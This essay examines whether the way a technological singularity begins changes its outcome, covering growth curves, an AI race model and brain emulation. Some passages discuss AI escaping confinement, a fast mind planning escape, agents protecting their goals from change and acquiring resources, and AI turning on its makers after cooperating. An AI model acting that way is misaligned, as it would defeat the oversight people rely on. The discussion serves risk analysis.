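# Whether the outcome of a technological singularity depends on how it begins, and the forecasts that put it between 2020 and 2030

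## What a technological singularity is and the ways it could begin

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than any human take over technical progress, and after which the old ways of predicting the future no longer work. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. Two further claims often come with it. One is that the outcome depends on how the greater intelligence first arises, so that a thinking computer, a copied brain and an enhanced human would each carry different odds of flourishing or extinction. The other is that the singularity is near, with several well-known forecasts putting it between about 2020 and 2030. Writers have used the word for at least four different things, so judging either claim requires knowing which meaning a writer intends.

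### The word and its senses

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary, Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Von Neumann was a mathematician who founded game theory and did early work on computers. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. That sentence is the only record of the conversation. It follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might some day lose interest in science, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men supplied the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved, such as zero for the function 1/x, whose size grows without limit as x approaches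 zero.

Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* supports interpreting the singularity in terms of ordinary technology. It described a "rapidly maturing crisis" and blamed it on technical progress in a world that had become too small and too poorly organised to hold it. So the oldest sense of "singularity" is accelerating change, with inventions arriving faster and faster until human life cannot go on in its old form.

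Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (reprinted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good proposed having a good enough machine design a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did.

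Good gave a fuller statement six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

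In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructed this argument premise by premise and found that it depends mostly on what he called the proportionality thesis, which is roughly that a gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligence. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers raised as an objection a case in which the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Intelligence then levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point. Each machine in this series still builds a better machine, as Good described, so an explosion also requires the gains to stay large. According to Chalmers, the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if the more intelligent systems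 are not the better designers.

Vinge took the word "singularity" from Ulam and the idea of runaway intelligence from Good. His own addition, in a 1983 magazine piece that Transpolitica quotes, was to compare the coming transition to a black hole, which nobody can see into from outside. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the Singularity as the point where people must discard their old models because a new reality rules. Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about "normal progress". He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

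Vinge used an analogy to explain why greater intelligence would make the future unpredictable when faster trains and cheaper computers do not. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Nothing in the earlier history of animals would have prepared an observer for cities, and a mind as far above humans as humans are above animals would create the same sort of gap. Vinge also distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs very fast ("weak superhumanity") from one that differs in kind ("strong superhumanity"), and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight. People can make some guesses about what fast human-like minds would do, but they can't predict a future shaped by minds that differ in kind.

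Each of these ideas could come true without the others. Technology could upend human life without any superhuman mind, which would fit Ulam's sentence but not Vinge's definition. Superhuman minds could also come from improving human brains, which would satisfy Vinge's definition without Good's self-improving machine. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools along these lines: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. In its strong form, the accelerating-change school holds that technology follows smooth curves, which makes it fairly predictable. But extending such a curve through the Singularity to predict what comes after it contradicts Vinge's sense of the word.

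The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term differently in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, the Singularity is a future period, not a point, in which technology changes so rapidly that it transforms human life irreversibly. The book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, refers to people merging with their technology until they are mostly non-biological. Kurzweil and Vinge are therefore predicting different events when they give dates for "the Singularity".

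The word has since been used even more loosely. Singularity University, a training organisation, has used it for the disruption that follows when a new technology, such as digital photography, overtakes an old one. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the dangers of AI, reports that people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) no longer use the term much. Chalmers himself used it only for Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge's sense best suits the two claims about routes and dates, because it allows the greater intelligence to arise in different ways and Vinge attached a date to it. Its drawback is that it specifies no measurement for telling when the event has begun, and by 2026 some heads of AI companies were saying it already had.

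### Five routes

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Later writers usually add brain emulation.

- Computers could "wake up", as he put it, and be superhumanly intelligent on their own. This is Good's picture and the one most people have in mind. Chalmers divides it by method into programming a mind directly, which he doubts will work, training one by machine learning, and evolving one through variation and selection.
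- A large computer network together with its users could become a single superhuman entity. The users are part of the mind here. Vinge's small-scale example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose "group mind" helped administrators keep complicated computers running. He thought the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.
- The link between a person and a computer could become so close that the person reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent. Vinge's examples run from portable access to a network up to direct connections into the brain.
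- Biology could improve the natural human intellect. Vinge gave this a single line. Chalmers fills it in with genetic, pharmacological and surgical methods, and even education.
- Brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. For Chalmers the copy has to simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

Unlike the other routes, emulation does not lead past human level when the method is perfected, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still only that brain. Chalmers points out that to get further, somebody has to run the copies on faster hardware, link many of them together, alter them, or use them to learn how brains work and then build something else.

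Vinge grouped networks and interfaces together as intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through tools and connections instead of building a separate mind. He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in the human brain. He had hoped it would also be safer, but ended up unsure. Amplification also tends to go unnoticed. He thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence, but nobody thought of the pair as a new kind of mind.

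The routes overlap. Chalmers counts a sufficiently intelligent person with brain implants as a form of AI, whereas Vinge's list would place that person under interfaces. Progress on one route also helps the others. Transpolitica describes feedback among all four of Vinge's routes, with better computers helping to design better implants, and people with better implants helping to design better computers. The route that first produces greater intelligence need not be the one that takes it furthest. Chalmers suspects that enhancement which keeps a biological brain at its core would be a first stage at best, because living tissue limits speed and the brain's architecture may limit thought. A "route", or mode of entry, therefore describes how a singularity begins, and whether that has a lasting effect is a separate question.

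### Three kinds of growth

Writers on the Singularity use "exponential" freely, often to mean no more than "very fast". Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway". The word has an exact meaning, though, and arguments about dates turn on it. Let x be some measure of capability, and suppose that the speed at which it grows depends on how much of it there already is:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here k sets the pace, and p describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

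When p = 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant at 0.693/k. If k is about 0.35 a year, x doubles about every two years. It grows without limit but is finite at any given date.

When p is above 1 the growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, at which x becomes infinite. If x starts at 1, that happens after 1/((p − 1)k) years. Take p = 2 and k = 0.04. The doublings last 12.5 years, then 6.25, then a little over 3, and the curve reaches infinity in year 25. Lower p to 1.1 with the same k, and it takes 250 years. (When p is below 1 the doublings get longer, and growth falls behind any exponential.)

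Logistic growth has a ceiling, C. Multiplying the exponential law by a braking term gives dx/dt = k x (1 − x/C). The braking term has little effect while x is small, but it slows growth toward zero as x approaches C.

| Year | Exponential, doubling every 2 years | Hyperbolic, p = 2 and k = 0.04 | Logistic, same k as the exponential, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.7 | 31 |
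| 20 | 1,024 | 5 | 506 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 25 | 804 |
| 30 | 32,768 | none: infinite at year 25 | 970 |

After ten years, the exponential and logistic columns differ by about 3 per cent, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. Someone with only those ten years of data could not tell whether growth would level off. The hyperbolic curve grows slowly for most of the period and overtakes the exponential only about a day and a half before the end of year 25.

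One argument for a near Singularity converts exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the newest computers. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Chalmers quotes, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The growth is exponential in the designers' own working time, but in calendar time it is hyperbolic and follows the law with p = 2.

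Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere. The date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity is therefore best read as the latest time by which the equation must have broken down. But Vinge's Singularity does not require infinite growth, so a logistic curve would be enough if it levelled off far enough above human ability. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

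### Why the two claims are separate

The claim about routes is conditional. It compares the outcome distribution (the probabilities of the possible results, from flourishing to extinction) given one route with the distribution given another, and it contains no date. Vinge explained the idea behind it by noting that small things set off even the largest avalanches. He thought people therefore had some freedom to choose the initial conditions, though the right nudge might be hard to find. Ten years earlier, in the 1983 piece, he had sounded more fatalistic, writing that the choice between silicon and DNA would "have little effect on the ultimate results". The two remarks are in tension but do not quite contradict each other, since initial conditions cover more than the material a mind is made of.

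The claim about dates concerns only when a singularity happens, so it can be right or wrong whether or not the outcome depends on how the singularity begins. If nothing superhuman appeared until 2090, every forecast for the 2020s would be wrong, but the route would still matter a great deal if emulated people would treat everyone else far better than newly designed machines would. The forecasts would be right if a superhuman mind appeared in 2028, but the route would make no difference if competition among that mind's successors pushed the world to the same end whatever the first one was.

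An early date would rule out some of the ways a Singularity could begin. Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the trend in computer hardware, which he tied to computers, networks and interfaces but not to biology. A child born with an improved brain would need about twenty years to become an engineer, so a Singularity before 2030 could hardly begin with children who are not yet born.

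## Why the route might change the outcome, and why it might not

Vinge thought that nobody could stop the Singularity if it was possible, because a government that forbade an advance in automation would only make sure that someone else got it first. Even so, his avalanche comparison led him to hope that people could make things happen "in ways that are less inimical than others". This is possible only if different beginnings lead, at least on average, to different outcomes.

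### The claim in exact form

Write R for the route and O for the outcome. The outcome depends on the route if, for some outcome o and some pair of routes r₁ and r₂,

P(O = o | R = r₁) ≠ P(O = o | R = r₂)

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, the probability of extinction given that the first superhuman mind is a machine might differ from the probability given that it is an enhanced human. Two such probabilities would hardly ever be exactly equal, so the claim that they differ is almost certain to be true and not very interesting. The important questions are how big the difference is and which route it favours.

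Someone who wants to act on the claim also needs evidence that the route affects the outcome. People who carry umbrellas get wet more often than people who don't, because they tend to carry them when it rains, but leaving the umbrella at home wouldn't keep them drier. Similarly, good outcomes could be more common when the singularity begins through enhancement, even if promoting enhancement would not make a good outcome more likely.

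People also have to agree on what a good outcome is. Chalmers pointed out that replacing all humans with other minds would plausibly be bad from the human standpoint, while someone who values a life by its intelligence and complexity could argue that it was good. Below, a disaster means a disaster for humans.

### Four channels

The route could most obviously change the outcome by shaping the goals of the first superhuman minds. Chalmers expected those minds to pass their values on to the systems they build, so early values might largely determine what happens later. He thought enhanced or copied humans would probably keep basic human values, whose faults people at least understand. A machine designed from scratch does not inherit those values. If it valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run.

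Vinge, by contrast, feared that amplifying individual people would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought a newly built creature might be gentler than one descended from "fang and talon". Neither man had evidence about how either kind of superhuman mind would behave. So differences in goals are a reason to expect the route to matter, but not yet a reason to prefer the human routes.

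The route may also affect how much time people have to notice and correct a mistake. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, in which everything depends on preparations already in place. Biological enhancement could hardly go that fast. Chalmers suggested slowing the machine route by giving the first systems a strong aversion to building successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He also thought people could keep early systems in a sealed virtual world for a while, though he expected a superintelligence to get out if it wanted to. Vinge thought confinement impractical even for a human-like mind that runs fast. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan an escape during one minute of their time.

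More time also has a drawback. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, lists better control as a possible benefit of a slower takeoff, but it also lists a higher chance that several rival powers share the result, which Bostrom thought bad.

The outcome may also depend on how many actors hold the new power. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* contrasts a world controlled by a single superintelligent agent (a "singleton") with one in which several agents each control some of the resources. If AI developers sell their advances as soon as they make them, rivals can keep up, which favours several powers. One project may pull ahead if developers instead keep their advances to improve their own systems. The two cases call for different precautions. Under a singleton, almost everything depends on whether its values are compatible with human survival, while institutions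 that reward cooperation may matter more when there are several powers. The route could affect which case arises. Hoffman suggests that a copied brain might contain no separate algorithms to take and reuse, which would leave a conqueror less to gain.

Neither concentrating control of AI nor spreading it widely is obviously safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tries to use AI to gain sole dominance, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, and they propose building a system of deterrence on that threat. They also warn that if AI systems skilled in hacking and virology spread widely, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe.

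The last channel is the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls trying to influence this order differential technological development. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his 2019 definition, which is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that protect against such threats. The order can matter even if every feasible technology eventually gets built, because a vaccine, for example, is worth more before an epidemic than after it. This responds to the common worry that steering is futile if all these technologies will arrive anyway.

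Bostrom applied this idea to routes in The Conversation's *Five Ways the Superintelligence Revolution Might Happen* (2014), where he suggested that the most attractive path might be to improve human thinking first. In the book, he argued that enhanced people might make more progress on the control problem (getting a superintelligence to do what its makers intend) before an intelligence explosion. He thought that problem leaves little room for trial and error and may demand extreme intellectual ability, more than building the machine does.

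The drawback is that the world then goes through two dangerous transitions, first to enhanced humans and then to AI. If the first carries a risk a and the second a risk b, the total risk is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 40 per cent risk, which enhanced humans would cut to 30 per cent. If the transition to enhanced humans carries a 10 per cent risk, the total is 37 per cent, slightly better than going straight to AI. If it carries a 15 per cent risk, the total is 40.5 per cent, which is slightly worse.

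### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best worked-out account of how several of these channels interact, using a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

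A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it was going to win anyway, which costs ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

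s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1, and the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

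The table gives the probabilities of disaster that follow from the paper's formulas when μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every case in the table, and lower enmity never raises it. Surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble. The other patterns have exceptions. When capability and enmity both matter little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can help, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5,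 going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The route could change the numbers that go into these equations, although it isn't a variable in them. The most important number is μ, which measures how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues treat μ as mostly a property of the technology, and suggest favouring technological paths on which risk-taking gains a team little. This is a specific way the outcome could depend on the route, but we can't tell from it which route has the higher μ, and nobody has measured μ for any of them.

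The model's main simplification is to assume that safety always slows a team down. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objected that a system may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. If so, teams have less reason to skimp on safety than they do in the model. The model also assumes that teams choose only once, that they all share the same level of enmity, and that there is no regulator.

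Even so, the public-information case is close to a current policy argument. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) relayed proposals for governing automated AI research, one of which is to extend the American lead in AI so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. In the model, a longer lead increases safety, but rivals have no way to attack the leader, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage it. Another proposal is more transparency about automated AI research. The model need not count against this, because it concerns what rival teams know about each other, and a government could learn a great deal without telling the rivals.

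### Why every route might lead to the same place

Competition is one reason to doubt that the way a singularity begins affects its outcome. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to keep a superhuman mind safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous models. The same pressure would act on the successors of an enhanced human. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review named after Bostrom's book, recounts a related argument about hybrids by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He argued that the matter in a brain could provide far more computing power than the brain uses, so a hybrid of human and machine must either limit its machine part or become, in effect, a machine. On that view, enhancing humans is a slower way of creating a superhuman machine.

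Goertzel, who builds AI systems himself, replied that humans have not made ants obsolete, and that people and hybrids may still shape how superintelligence begins. The ant comparison offers little reassurance, because ants have no say in what humans build. His second point is stronger, but it holds only if early influence lasts, which depends on how many actors there are. Hoffman argues that a singleton, a single actor in control, would have both the motive and the means to suppress rivals. If one forms early, competition stops and the first winner's goals could last indefinitely, so the route would matter enormously. Otherwise, competition has a long time to erode the first minds' goals.

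Shared instrumental aims are another reason to expect the same outcome from every route. Bostrom argued that a broad spectrum of intelligent agents would pursue certain sub-goals, such as protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. If he is right, minds from every route might compete with humans for the same resources. Goertzel objected that nobody knows whether a "wide range" means 90 per cent of the minds likely to exist or a hundredth of 1 per cent. He also argued that the minds people build will not be random samples from all possible minds, because they will develop from a particular starting point, in contact with humans.

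Goertzel's second objection was to the expectation of doom, but it also supports the case for route dependence. If a mind's origins shape it, different origins can produce different minds. Bostrom's thesis is also about means more than ends, so two agents with the same instrumental aim can produce very different outcomes. For example, a person might gather resources to feed a city, while a machine might gather them to make paperclips.

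Goertzel's broader complaint was that Bostrom keeps moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. That seems fair, but Goertzel says his own view, that advanced AI is more likely to do good than harm, is an intuition he can't prove. Neither gives the probabilities needed for the formal claim.

The routes could also converge on something good. Chalmers considered a view he associated with Immanuel Kant, that a fully rational mind would also be fully moral. If greater intelligence brings that kind of rationality, any route that leads to enough intelligence would end with benevolent minds. Chalmers leaned toward David Hume's view that a mind could have any goals, however rational it was.

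Another objection is that the routes overlap and feed into one another too much to be compared separately. Bostrom called this technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to bring another with it. His main example was that research toward brain emulation might first produce AI loosely modelled on the brain. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares that kind of AI with two other pathways, and Bostrom thought it the least safe of the three. Someone who funds a route because it seems safer could therefore end up advancing a more dangerous one.

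Finally, one route may appear riskier than another only because it tends to lead to an earlier singularity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 40 per cent for any singularity before 2040 and 20 per cent for any later one, whatever the route. Suppose also that a singularity has an 80 per cent chance of coming before 2040 if it begins with machine intelligence, and a 10 per cent chance if it begins with enhancement. The overall risk is then 36 per cent for the machine route and 22 per cent for enhancement, although only the date affects the risk. In this example, delaying AI would reduce the risk, but replacing it with enhancement at the same date would not.

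Bostrom's discussion of computer hardware shows how this could happen. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, faster hardware progress would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers rely on brute force in place of understanding. It would probably also make the takeoff faster and give small, less careful projects a better chance. Faster hardware progress could therefore change the date, the speed and the actors without changing the route. Similarly, if only cautious governments ever tried enhancement, it would look safe because of who was doing it.

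### An example with two routes

The spillover between routes can be worked through with a simple sum. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose AI comes first with probability 0.9 and then carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster, while enhanced humans come first with probability 0.1 and carry a 10 per cent chance. The overall risk is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%

Now suppose a large research programme moves ten points of probability from AI to enhancement:

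0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

That is a gain of two points. But the programme may also produce discoveries that AI developers use to go faster with less care. If this raises the risk on the AI route to 33 per cent, the sum becomes

0.8 × 33% + 0.2 × 10% = 28.4%

The programme has made the world slightly more dangerous, even though enhancement is only a third as risky as AI was before the programme began. A rise of only 2.5 points in the AI risk, to 32.5 per cent, is enough to cancel the benefit. Spillover can also lower the risk. If the programme produced people who understood the control problem better, and the AI risk fell to 25 per cent, the total risk would be 22 per cent.

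In both cases the effect on the AI route outweighs the effect of switching, because AI still comes first four times out of five. Cutting the risk on the AI route from 30 per cent to about 27.8 would produce the same two-point gain without any switching. When one route is much more likely than the others, making it slightly safer can help as much as a large shift to another route.

### What could test the claim

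Nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting singularities, since there will be at most one. We would also learn less from that one than we might expect. Suppose one theory gives the machine route a 30 per cent chance of disaster, another gives it 10 per cent, and someone thinks the two theories equally likely. If machines come first and all goes well, that person's confidence in the second theory should rise only from 50 per cent to about 56. A disaster would be stronger evidence, but there might be nobody left to use it. Neither outcome would show how another route would have gone.

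The steps inside each channel are easier to test. Goertzel proposed experiments on AI systems below human level to find out when they turn on their makers after a period of cooperation, and whether their relationship with the makers affects this. The time available depends partly on whether AI advances in a sudden jump. *Superintelligence 27* mentions a project that collects abrupt jumps in other technologies, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, to judge how likely such a jump is. Researchers can also observe whether AI companies sell their best systems or keep them for their own use, which bears on how many actors will share the power.

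The racing model predicts that a leading team will spend less on precautions as its rivals get closer, which could be checked before any singularity. Spillover can also be observed, in the people, money and results that move from one field to another. If most of a programme's spending on enhancement ended up speeding up AI, that would seriously weaken the case for the programme, even if enhanced humans were a much safer way for a singularity to begin.

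## Routes through human minds

Three of the routes begin with people instead of a newly designed machine. People can use better tools and link themselves more closely to computers, researchers can copy a brain into software, or medicine can improve the brain. All three appeal to those who worry about the goals of a new kind of mind, because the first superhuman minds would start out with human goals. The speed of each route matters as much as its safety, because starting with human goals does little good if machine intelligence arrives first.

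### Tools, networks and brain links

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would be easier than creating pure AI because it adds to an intelligence that already works. He saw a possible precedent in the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life may have begun as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. This is not a very comforting model for humanity's future, because biological life eventually continued without the crystals.

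Most of the projects Vinge proposed were modest. He wanted decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and networks that let a team work as a single unit. He also suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, which he hoped would do for amplification what computer chess had done for AI. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), by the former world champion Garry Kasparov, describes a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. That result supported Vinge, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In chess, at least, amplification was a stage on the way to machines playing alone.

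A simple formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows why this might happen elsewhere. Suppose a person does a share h of a job, and a machine does the rest k times faster than before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/k)

If a person keeps 20 per cent of the work and a machine does the rest 100 times faster than the person would, the whole job gets done 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would make it only 5 times faster. To exceed that limit, the person must either work faster or do less of the work, and doing less gradually turns amplification into AI.

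Brain links are an attempt at the second option. Vinge thought a slow link was feasible because people learn flexibly, so the electrodes might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick items from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about 1 million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes precisely. A fast link that added to the brain's existing paths, instead of using one of them, would be much harder. Vinge suggested that the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

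Implants are still slow. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient, who is paralysed, had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, less than a tenth of Vinge's lower figure. By September 2025, the company said twelve people had its device. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, implants of this general kind usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, about one in 86 million of those in a human brain. Adding electrodes means pushing more needles through living tissue, which damages it.

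A faster link between brain and computer might not help much. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, talking or solving puzzles, although their senses take in vastly more. If that's right, the main limit is inside the brain, and a faster link wouldn't remove it. Current implants restore abilities that patients have lost, but none has made anyone more intelligent than a healthy person with a keyboard.

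Vinge had hoped amplification would be safer because it lets people take part in the change, but in the end he was sure only that it might give them more options. He softened his fear of a "sinister elite" by allowing that people may not need to compete so ruthlessly in a world where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. The risk of such an elite probably depends on the kind of amplification. An operation that only a few thousand people could afford would be more likely to create one than a tool that anyone can use for a few dollars a month, which spreads its benefits widely.

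### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, following Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer very well but would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

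In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided whole brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, researchers chemically preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 such microscopes about five years. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, estimates that scanning one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. A newer method swells the tissue with a gel until the connections between neurons are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The essay estimates that this method could reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years if it were combined with faster optics than anyone has yet used with it.

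Translation turns the pictures into a working model. Software traces each neuron through the slices, and people correct its mistakes. In one sample of human cortex, correction took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, a brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Schons reports that a Google program called PATHFINDER reduces the human work about eightyfold. If that held for a human brain, nearly 4 billion hours would remain, or close to 2 million working years, so the correction has to become almost fully automatic.

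The finished wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, but not how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the connections change with experience. To find that out, researchers need recordings from living brains, and these are very incomplete. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover half of its roughly 300 neurons for a few minutes while the worm is held still. The rules of learning are even harder to work out, because they involve changes over hours and days, and the microscopes that can show individual connections destroy the tissue. According to the LessWrong essay, a copy made without those rules would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but never form a new memory.

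Running the model is the most advanced of Bostrom's stages. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (the chips that also run AI), at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The simulation was nowhere near a copy of a person, because the team guessed the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of its real number of connections.

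### How far emulation has got

The largest finished brain map is of a fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and others. Simulations cover larger brains in less detail. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 model of the mouse cortex that has nearly ten million neurons and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

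A virtual fly that drew much attention in March 2026 shows how easily people can overrate this work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the claim, made by Eon Systems. In the company's video, the fly walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and eats. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. It describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that receives signals from the virtual body every 15 milliseconds. A handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain then steer separate programs already trained to move the legs like a fly's. A real fly has more than 1,000 such command neurons. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

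Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had been working since the previous December on connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, and published the result in response to Eon's announcement. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that she and her team successfully trained the combination to walk. A walking fly body is therefore poor evidence that the brain model driving it is accurate. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company had not made a full copy of a fly.

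In a timing model by Sandberg, emulating a human requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Emulation becomes possible only when the last of these four conditions is met. Scanning and neuroscience are currently holding it back. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could take three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could slip by 20 to 50 years.

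The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise says that human emulation is probably a few decades away, and the philosopher Saad (2025) calls progress on emulation modest compared with progress in AI. New money is arriving, including for a Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. The scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

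### Would copied people be safer?

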